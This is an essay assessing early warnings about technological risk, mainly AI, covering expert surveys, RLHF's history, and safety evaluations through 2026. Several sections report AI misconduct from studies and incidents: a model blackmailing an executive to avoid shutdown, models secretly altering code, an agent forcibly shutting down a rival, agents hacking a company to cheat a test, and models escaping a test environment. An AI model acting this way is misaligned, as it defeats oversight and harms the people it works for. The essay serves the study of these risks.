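A successful warning can look just like a false alarm, because a prevented disaster leaves little trace. Suppose that experts issue 100 warnings, 20 of them about real dangers. People act on half of each kind and prevent eight of the ten real disasters they try to stop. Among the 50 warnings that people acted on, a historian will find two disasters and 48 cases in which nothing happened. Eight of those 48 were successes, but their outcomes look the same as those of the 40 false alarms. People write books about the ten disasters that followed ignored warnings.

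If disaster followed 4% of the warnings that societies acted on and 20% of those they ignored, comparing the two groups would show that action helped. But that comparison requires a complete list of warnings, which doesn't exist, and real societies are more likely to act on warnings that already look serious.

Asilomar's warning is unusual because it was later tested. After the rules were relaxed, scientists did most of the feared experiments with few precautions, and nothing terrible happened, so the original danger must have been small. If people obey a warning permanently, as many biologists hope they will with mirror bacteria, they never get this evidence.

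Szilárd is remembered because he turned out to be right, while other physicists of the 1930s who patented ideas that came to nothing have been forgotten. Grace acknowledges that the actions she examined at Asilomar were likely to look effective, since people had picked them out afterwards as important. When she asked Wellerstein for other cases in which somebody foresaw a problem years ahead and did something useful about it, he could offer only the predictions of nuclear missiles and hydrogen bombs made at the end of the Second World War. He said people had done little about missiles except invest in the technology.

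A fairer test would start with warnings recorded before anyone knew the outcome, such as every technological danger discussed in scientific journals in 1970, and track what happened in each case. Many of the cases would be dull, but those are the ones most needed to judge how often an early warning is worth acting on.

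## What early research on AI risk achieved

Artificial intelligence is a fairer test of early warnings than nuclear weapons or genetic engineering, because people recorded both their fears and their doubts long before anyone could check them. MIRI was founded in 2000, and for about two decades a few researchers studied the dangers of machines that nobody knew how to build.

### What experts expected

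Most AI researchers thought such machines were very far off. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 participants answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About four fifths chose "more than 50 years" or "never" (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the organisers chose partly in memory of the geneticists' meeting. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that its members doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, or that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers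 design computers more intelligent than themselves. One subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. AI scientists at the time openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

The panel still saw value in early research. Its members wanted better ways to understand and verify how complex systems behave, and some asked for a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could estimate its likelihood. Another subgroup warned that criminals and hostile governments might put AI into malware, and recommended defensive research before there was any evidence of such crimes. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running project of that name to the panel's work.

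In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that nobody on the panel felt much urgency and that warnings from outside the field seemed alarmist. Five years later, many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because computer vision was starting to work. This progress seems to have persuaded them more than the arguments had.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Ord relied on this survey in 2014 when he advised building capacity first. The table gives each group's median answers and the average probability its members gave to an existential catastrophe if such machines were built.

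| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |

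People who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to reply, and the first two groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised. The most-cited authors had no such connection, but the few who replied still gave an 8% chance of an existential catastrophe and were much less comfortable than the panel had been.

It is too early to say whether these forecasts were right. As of December 2026, AI does not meet the definition, since robots still can't do most physical jobs, but that is consistent with a 10% chance by 2024. It is more useful to compare what the survey implies about the next two years with what forecasters say now. Linear interpolation between the most-cited authors' first two medians gives about a 13% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 and 16% by the end of 2028. Given that such AI has not arrived by now, this implies about a 4% chance that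 it will arrive in the next two years.

Current forecasts are much higher. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a November conversation in which Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%.

The panel's doubts about computers improving computers have held up less well than the survey. AI has probably caused most of the recent doubling in the speed of Anthropic's progress, but mainly by assisting people, so this is not yet the explosion the panel had in mind. Still, even specialists underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

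### A concept that lasted

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, but there is a 30% chance that somebody will turn it off first. Its chance of success is 63%. Disabling its off switch raises this to 90%, whether the task is curing a disease or making paper clips. Similar reasoning applies to gaining resources and preventing changes to its goals. Bostrom later called this pattern instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

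The argument assumes only that a machine chooses actions for their expected results. It does not depend on how the machine works, which is probably why it remained relevant after researchers built a kind of AI that Omohundro had not described.

For 17 years nobody could properly test the 2008 prediction that AI systems would resist being shut down, because no system could understand a threat to switch it off. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of the trials.

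This is weaker confirmation of the early warnings than it seems. The scenario left the model few other ways to avoid shutdown. The models had also learned from vast amounts of human writing, including stories about machines that resist being shut down, some of which drew on the early warnings. They may therefore have been imitating a familiar plot instead of calculating how to reach a goal.

An update by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues adds four failures from simulated high-stakes work. Models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, and coached whistleblowers. Omohundro's argument doesn't specifically predict these failures. Helping with fraud may even show too much obedience, which was not the early writers' main worry.

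A different test in 2026 more closely matched the prediction about resources. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations. Claude Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival agent. Anthropic had designed the conditions to bring out dangerous tendencies, so the result doesn't indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

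### A theory for machines that did not arrive

Researchers who wanted more than general concepts had to guess what advanced AI would be like. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which approaches might contribute most to developing it, and let them choose several. The most common choice was cognitive science, at 48%. Only 40% chose neural networks, the approach behind today's leading systems, and about a third chose methods that were still completely unknown.

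MIRI tried to avoid this guess by studying an idealised reasoner. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how a machine could safely build a more capable successor. They imagined an agent that takes an action only when it can prove that doing so serves its goal. Before this agent can let a successor act freely, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true.

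A result in logic called Löb's theorem prevents the agent from giving general approval to a successor that reasons with the same formal system. The theorem implies that a consistent system containing arithmetic can prove "if this system can prove a claim, the claim is true" only for claims it can already prove. The agent can approve a successor with a weaker system, but that successor can then approve only something weaker still. An agent whose system was five steps above the weakest one would run out of acceptable systems after five generations, even though successors were meant to be more capable.

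MIRI's researchers found partial ways around the obstacle and did other original mathematics, including a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Meanwhile, other researchers built AI by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network until its output improved. Such a network doesn't prove that an action is good before taking it, so the obstacle doesn't directly affect how it behaves. In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research, most of which it kept private, and in 2020 it said this research had largely failed. In 2024 it prioritized policy and public communication, and the team doing the older mathematical work left.

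The question behind the theory has remained more relevant than the theory itself. AI systems now help to develop their successors, and developers want to know whether a model will pass on the aims that people intended. They investigate this by testing models, monitoring them and examining their internal workings, and the mathematics of 2013 doesn't help them do so. This is a clear case of nearsightedness, although it took up the time of only a handful of mathematicians. Some of them still hope that the theory will matter for later systems, which remains possible.

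### A method that carried over

Many early writers worried about how anyone could write human values into a formula for a machine to maximise. In 2015 Paul Christiano began publishing on another approach, in which people judge a system's behaviour and train it to do what they judge good. Two years later he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described a working version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

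A person looks at two outputs, A and B, and chooses the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score, r, that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. The main system then practises producing outputs with high scores, so people don't have to judge every attempt. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip without anyone having to write a formula for a good one. It learned from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

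The move to language took longer. Christiano says that a 2017 attempt with an older type of language network wasn't promising enough to continue, and that his forecasts for the next two stages were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language project in 2019. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Each stage built on the one before, and the sequence took seven years from 2015, which is some evidence for Ord's point about serial depth.

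RLHF carried over because it depends on people's ability to compare outputs, and hardly at all on what is inside the machine. Its main weakness carried over too. People reward what looks good to them, which may not be good, as Christiano expected in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defends the method as a basic step researchers had to take before tackling harder problems. He also thinks a lot of older alignment work dealt with parts of the problem that RLHF solves and missed the important ways it fails.

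Researchers who work on these systems disagree more about future models than about present ones. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models were pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about later ones. Paul Christiano is more alarmed. He thinks that unless development slows, there is a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Christiano, who invented the most widely used method to come out of the early work, doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under human control.

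In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz finds this picture remarkably close, apart from the timing, to the one Christiano might have given in 2016. That could mean the early picture was right, or that it was general enough to fit many possible histories.

### People and institutions

Christiano's career also shows how early research produced people who could respond to the risks later. He led alignment work at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He recently joined OpenAI's board. The center's team that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities became METR, which Beth Barnes leads. METR now examines the leading companies' safety claims. With Redwood Research, another safety group, it documented how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat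 on a test.

The same history makes some people distrust METR. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that METR can't be independent, citing a New York Post report that Christiano once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests otherwise, but conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a field that began as a small circle of friends and colleagues.

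Bringing in outsiders doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as the first of its "embedded evaluators", who are supposed to have access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that people in this role shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

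### How safe the systems are in late 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how far early concepts have entered ordinary practice. Much of its argument concerns whether models have hidden abilities, could have harmful aims that tests have missed, or might deliberately underperform. Early writers worried about machines that would behave well only until they were strong enough to stop behaving well. Among the limits of its analysis, Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

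METR agreed with the new rating in October, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

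This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. METR had much more access to non-public data for its November review of automated research. Even so, the October finding is discouraging because, after two decades of work, the best available argument that a leading company's models are safe is still largely that they are too weak to do enormous harm, and that argument will stop holding as they improve.

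An incident that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July shows what early researchers foresaw and what they missed. In three cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the usual cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in another company's test environment had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incident to poor operational security and two alignment problems: a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning. Anthropic later found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

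Early researchers wrote a great deal about machines that do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. Motivated reasoning fits their picture less well, because they usually imagined a machine that saw the world accurately and wanted the wrong thing. They also had a different idea of how an AI would escape confinement. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations and persuaded two people to let it out. The models that got out in 2026 didn't need to persuade anyone, because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

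### Whether the warnings sped up AI

The most serious criticism of the early work is that it sped up the development of dangerous AI. MIRI's founders at first wanted superhuman AI to arrive sooner, and turned to its risks a few years later. In 2010 two of DeepMind's founders met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference that MIRI ran. Worry about who would control AI helped motivate the founding of OpenAI in 2015, and some of its staff later left to start Anthropic because they wanted more attention to safety.

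In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was writing about one of his sharpest critics and may have been exaggerating, but he was in a position to know what had influenced OpenAI's founding.

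Defenders can reply that the main technical advances came from elsewhere. Researchers in Toronto, with no connection to this community, showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images. Christiano makes the same point about language models. Mainstream language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design these models use, and Alec Radford's work on training it to predict text had nothing to do with alignment. But Radford did that work at OpenAI, so this reply doesn't show that the advances were fully independent of the early warnings.

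People have argued about RLHF in more detail. In the discussion of Christiano's 2023 post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded mostly because of RLHF and had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. When he learned that it had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate by half.

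Christiano thought RLHF deserved much less of the credit. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and the underlying models had improved a lot since most people last looked. He expected that training on good written examples would have worked nearly as well. Habryka answered with Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted some users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the alternative to RLHF was much less suitable for sale. The example is interesting evidence, but it covers only one product and depends on that guess.

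Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing on the numbers than on the causes. Habryka estimated total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly into AGI and so have three to five times the effect, or roughly three to ten weeks. Christiano guessed that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks, and that his own contribution from 2017 to 2020 was a few days.

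These figures may be too low. By 2026 a critic could point to $500 billion in computing deals at Anthropic alone. If ChatGPT's success was a main cause of that boom, a $10 billion estimate leaves out most of ChatGPT's effect. If cheaper computing and better models would have started the boom within a year anyway, the estimate could be about right. Calculating the figures required an assumption about whether the boom would have happened anyway, so they can't be used to settle that question.

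Another commenter in the same discussion argued against defending the early researchers on the grounds that RLHF was inevitable. If other people would have developed it anyway, the early researchers did little harm but also little good. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, which seems right but applies to the harm as well as the good.

Amodei offers a different defence, arguing that safety-minded people can do more from the front of the field. In October 2026 he answered complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. These included Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research and a new safety policy that dropped its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that risks were under control. Amodei's reply, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a "race to the top" in which a leading company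 raises standards for everyone. He says Anthropic held back its Mythos models from general release between February and June 2026 so that selected partners could first strengthen their defences against cyberattacks.

That delay was costly, and it probably made some companies safer. But in two of Amodei's other examples, Anthropic set a higher standard and its rivals didn't follow, which counts against his theory. He says competitors advertise their looser restrictions on biology to win customers from Anthropic, and that as far as he knows no other leading company has copied its refusal to sell to firms under Chinese control. His better example is SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic supported, because a law also binds unwilling companies.

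### If the work had begun later

We can't know how the last two decades would have gone without the early researchers. If the work had started in 2015, once machine perception was visibly improving, somebody could have quickly repeated Omohundro's argument, and the blackmail experiment would still have had to wait for models that could read email. Christiano himself thinks that RLHF would have been developed eventually. People with ten years' experience and organisations with established reputations would have been harder to replace quickly, which roughly fits Ord's advice to build capacity first.

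But in that history, some of the companies might also not exist, or might have started later under people who cared less about safety. The benefit of early work depends on whether it sped up safety methods more than it sped up dangerous AI. If it brought dangerous AI ten weeks closer and useful safety methods a year closer, people gained about ten months. If it brought both two years closer, they gained no extra protection and lost two years in which governments could have prepared. Even for RLHF, estimates of how much closer the work brought dangerous AI range from days to months, and nobody seems to have carefully estimated how much closer early work brought useful safety methods.

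No country has developed advanced AI without an early safety community, so there is no direct comparison to show what the early research achieved. China comes closest, but its companies built their language models after OpenAI had published how RLHF worked.

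## How research priorities for these risks have been set

The people who studied AI risk in the 2000s mostly chose the subject themselves, because an argument had convinced them. Later funders and governments had to justify how they chose among dangers, and then among lines of work. They have used formulas, surveys, structured searches for new issues, agendas written by researchers, and official assessments. Nobody can yet judge these methods by how many existential catastrophes they prevented, but some of the resulting lists are more than ten years old, which is long enough to see what they left out.

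### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, compares problems using three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Tractability, which it calls solvability, is how much of the problem they would solve by doubling their effort. Neglectedness depends on how little effort the problem already receives. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, an essay on the method, gives the three factors in units that can be multiplied together:

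(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The percentage of the problem solved is the denominator of the first factor and the numerator of the second, so it cancels when the factors are multiplied. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way, leaving the good that one more dollar would do.

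Here is an example that compares two risks. The probabilities are Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, and the other inputs are invented.

| | Advanced AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 10% | 3% |
| Present spending per year | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Share of the risk removed by doubling that spending | 1% | 1% |
| Increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 1% | 0.1% |
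| Share of the risk removed by the extra $1 million | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Cut in existential risk, in percentage points | 0.001 | 0.00003 |

With these inputs, an extra million dollars does about 33 times as much good when spent on AI safety as on pandemics. If spending on AI safety were $1 billion instead, the ratio would fall to about 3.3. If doubling that spending also removed only 0.1% of the AI risk, the extra million would do three times as much good when spent on pandemics.

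80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* converts each factor into a score, with two points for every tenfold increase, so that users can add instead of multiplying. The two risks above would differ by about three points, which means one is roughly thirty times more pressing than the other. 80,000 Hours doesn't have much confidence in rankings based on a gap of three points or less.

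80,000 Hours says its scores sometimes imply that working on one problem is 10,000 times more effective than working on another, and that it doesn't believe them. That caution seems right, because the inputs to the scores can differ enormously between problems. In one of its comparisons, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on factory farming. Factory farming is therefore at least 3,000 times more neglected, before accounting for how much either problem matters or whether money would help.

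The main weakness is in estimating tractability. For malaria, past programmes show roughly what another million dollars buys. For a technology that doesn't exist, somebody has to guess, and the guess can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The result also depends on how broadly a problem is defined, since a narrow problem chosen for its promise will usually score higher than a broad one. And the formula counts the effort a problem receives now, although a danger thirty years away may attract far more before it arrives. 80,000 Hours suggests considering how resources are likely to change, but has no general solution to this.

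Finally, people can only put a problem through the formula if somebody has thought of it.

### Asking experts for probabilities

A survey is the quickest way to get the probabilities used in such a formula. In July 2008, at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute informally surveyed participants. For each kind of disaster, they gave their best guess at the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers.

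| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
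| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes together | – | – | 19% |

The participants' median estimates for AI are the same for a billion deaths and for extinction, as if an AI that could kill a billion people would almost certainly kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the median for extinction is a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths. The participants apparently thought that humanity could learn from a terrible natural pandemic but not from a terrible failure of AI.

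The causes at the top of the extinction column have no track record, so nobody can check those estimates. Molecular nanotechnology weapons, which shared first place with AI, still don't exist. COVID-19 killed millions of people twelve years later, but the participants had given such a disaster a 60% chance by 2100, and its occurrence is almost no evidence of whether their 5% for AI was accurate.

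Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the results cautiously. People tend to give a danger a higher total probability when a questionnaire breaks it into parts, and to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. The medians also leave out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If 21 people answered a question and another ten left it blank because they thought the chance was zero, counting those ten as zeros would move the median from the eleventh-lowest of the 21 answers to the sixth-lowest, which could be much smaller.

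The respondents were already concerned about such risks, which probably raised all the figures. Their concern might have had less effect on how the risks ranked, which is mostly what a funder needs to know when choosing between them.

### Searching for issues nobody has listed

A questionnaire like this one covers mainly dangers its designers already have in mind. Horizon scanning begins by asking people to suggest the issues. Researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere have run two scans of bioengineering. Kemp, Adam and colleagues, in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, describe the second, which had 38 participants from 13 countries.

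Each participant submitted two to five issues that were new, plausible and potentially important. The organisers merged duplicates, which left 83 issues. Participants then privately gave each issue a score of up to 1,000. Some people give high scores to everything, so the organisers subtracted each person's average from their scores and divided the results by the spread of that person's scores. An 800 from someone whose scores average 500 with a spread of 150 therefore counts as 2, while an 800 from someone with an average of 750 and a spread of 50 counts as 1.

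In October 2019, 25 of the participants attended a workshop in Cambridge to discuss the top 41 issues. At least two people had researched each issue beforehand as "cynics". The person who had proposed an issue could not speak until three others had spoken. After about ten minutes of discussion, everyone scored the issue again, still anonymously. The 20 issues with the highest scores made the final list.

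The discussion changed many participants' minds, and eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the final top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. The organisers had also secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues than they otherwise would. Four of those issues reached the final list, compared with about one expected from two ordinary participants. This suggests that people hold back their stranger ideas unless asked for them, which matters for efforts to get early warning of unlikely disasters.

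Such scans have had some success. Kemp and colleagues cite a long-running exercise on health that was right on 14 of 18 issues. Conservation scans identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before the public noticed them. The conservation examples are encouraging, but they don't include a count of the misses.

In 2017, Wintle, Boehm and colleagues published the first bioengineering scan in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*. They were right to include "platform technologies", which let vaccine makers adapt one design to many diseases, but listed them among the issues that would be most relevant after more than ten years. COVID-19 made these technologies urgent three years later.

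The 2017 scan came close to identifying mirror bacteria, though neither scan named them. One issue on its list was bacteria with an engineered genetic code. These cells misread natural genes, so a virus that infects them can't make copies of itself. Wintle and colleagues warned that this might produce "invulnerable microbes that could grow unchecked in natural ecosystems". Much of the worry about mirror bacteria, which appeared in *Science* seven years later, follows the same reasoning. The scan had found a mechanism that could make an organism dangerous, but nobody seems to have used it to look for other organisms that might share that mechanism.

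Altered genetic codes then disappeared from the 2020 list. This may be because about half the participants were new, but the scoring also rewards novelty, so an issue can lose points because an earlier scan has already made it known. This is the method's main weakness as a way of setting research priorities, because a serious danger needs attention long after it stops being new. The method is good at producing leads, but somebody else has to follow them up.

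### Agendas written by researchers

After agreeing that a danger deserves attention, AI researchers have usually decided what to study by holding a conference, circulating a draft and collecting signatures.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 that led to an open letter on AI research. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, dates the letter to 11 January and counts more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among its first signatories. Over 11,000 people have signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They include the founders of DeepMind and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

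The attached agenda, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out, began with AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Law and ethics came next, including who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. Then came four problems for computer scientists:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
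- Validity means making sure that a system that meets those requirements doesn't also do something unwanted. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns credit for the dirt it picks up might empty its bin and clean up the same dirt again.
- Security means keeping attackers from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping the ability to correct a system after it starts running.

Russell and colleagues put AI that might surpass people at most mental work last, under long-term priorities. They argued that a modest investment in research was justified if the probability of such AI was more than negligible, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. They also cautioned against trusting confident denials, noting that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain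 reaction.

Ten years later, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on a new agenda. A committee had prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and from the research plans of companies, governments and academics, and participants revised it over several rounds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) placed risk assessment first, then methods for developing trustworthy systems, then control after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports a second meeting that updated the agenda.

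| | 2015 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening topic | Effects on the economy | Risk assessment | Risk assessment |
| Other main topics | Law and ethics, verification, validity, security, control | Development, control | Development, control, societal resilience |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | In a separate long-term part | In the main list | In the main list |
| Research on policy | Included | Left out | Left out |

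The order isn't a strict ranking. Another passage of the 2025 agenda lists development before assessment, and the usual order may follow the steps of building and releasing a system. The change from 2015 is still informative, because questions that were long-term then had moved into the main list by 2025. In 2015 nobody could measure how dangerous a general-purpose AI was, because none existed. By 2025 companies had to decide whether particular models were safe to release, so methods of measuring the danger had become urgent.

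The general questions from 2015 have lasted better than the expected answers, much as in MIRI's work. Russell and colleagues hoped that engineers could build AI from separate parts and prove things about each one. The 2026 agenda still has a section on verification, which it also describes as the question of whether one has built the system right. But it uses "verification" to include any qualitative or quantitative grounds for thinking that a system meets its specification, which can be much weaker than a proof.

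In 2026 the organisers made societal resilience a separate topic because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough. The topic covers reporting incidents, monitoring AI after release and repairing vulnerable software quickly. Wildavsky would probably have supported this approach, at least for harms that societies can survive.

Agendas like these are useful for showing what a field agrees on, but less useful for choosing between topics. Researchers lose nothing by adding a topic to a list, and may gain funding if it is their own. The 2015 agenda was explicitly a set of examples. The Singapore agendas don't divide a budget between their topics, although the 2026 version identifies some as critical: research on preventing and withstanding misuse, on the safety of models that anyone can download, and on AI that might evade tests or oversight.

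More research may also not solve every problem on the list. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, developers lacked a strong enough reason to use the methods.

### Assessments ordered by governments

Unlike conferences, governments can both compare risks from different technologies and act on the comparison. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, according to Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024), who wrote the resulting report at RAND.

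The Act defines an existential risk as the potential for human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm civilisation or set it back worldwide (quoted in Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). Its definition of existential risk is narrower than Bostrom's because it leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. Under the Act, a lasting worldwide dictatorship, for instance, could count only as a global catastrophic risk, because it sets civilisation back.

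RAND's researchers examined AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. They found that overall risk had been rising in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade, while the risk from volcanoes and objects in space stayed about the same. This fits the view that most of the danger comes from what people do.

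The Department of Homeland Security published the report at the end of October 2024, six weeks before the warning about mirror bacteria appeared. A microbe that might destroy crops and forests as well as infect people does not clearly fit under any of RAND's six headings. An assessment organised around known hazards gives officials a basis for planning, but it can go out of date as soon as somebody identifies a new hazard.

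It is also only an assessment. *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the Act a blueprint for other countries but argues that no government has yet made a systematic effort to understand these risks as a whole.

### The 2014 list in hindsight

The Future of Humanity Institute named four technologies in the 2014 brief arguing for early action: synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence.

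Synthetic biology has become more worrying, partly because AI could help people misuse it. The brief treated biology and AI as separate dangers, but their combination is one of the most urgent problems of 2026. The brief described terrorists using cheap equipment and modest knowledge to make a pathogen that combined the worst features of natural ones. Nobody is known to have done this. Casper and Mindermann report that AI models now surpass PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge relevant to misuse, and that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of their models helping someone make a biological weapon. They think a major attack with AI's help may be possible within months or years.

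Geoengineering has moved more slowly. The institute thought a single country could already cool the planet with sulphate particles and might do so without understanding the effects. No country has tried it on a scale that would change the climate, though in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments. The worry remains reasonable, but events have neither confirmed nor refuted it.

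Distributed manufacturing looks like the weakest choice. The brief's extreme case was a household machine that builds products atom by atom, and nobody has one. People can print working guns at home, but they already could in 2014. A related problem has appeared in biology. Kemp and colleagues describe "cloud labs", which run experiments for customers who never visit. The staff may not know why a customer wants a result, so a dangerous project could be harder to recognise.

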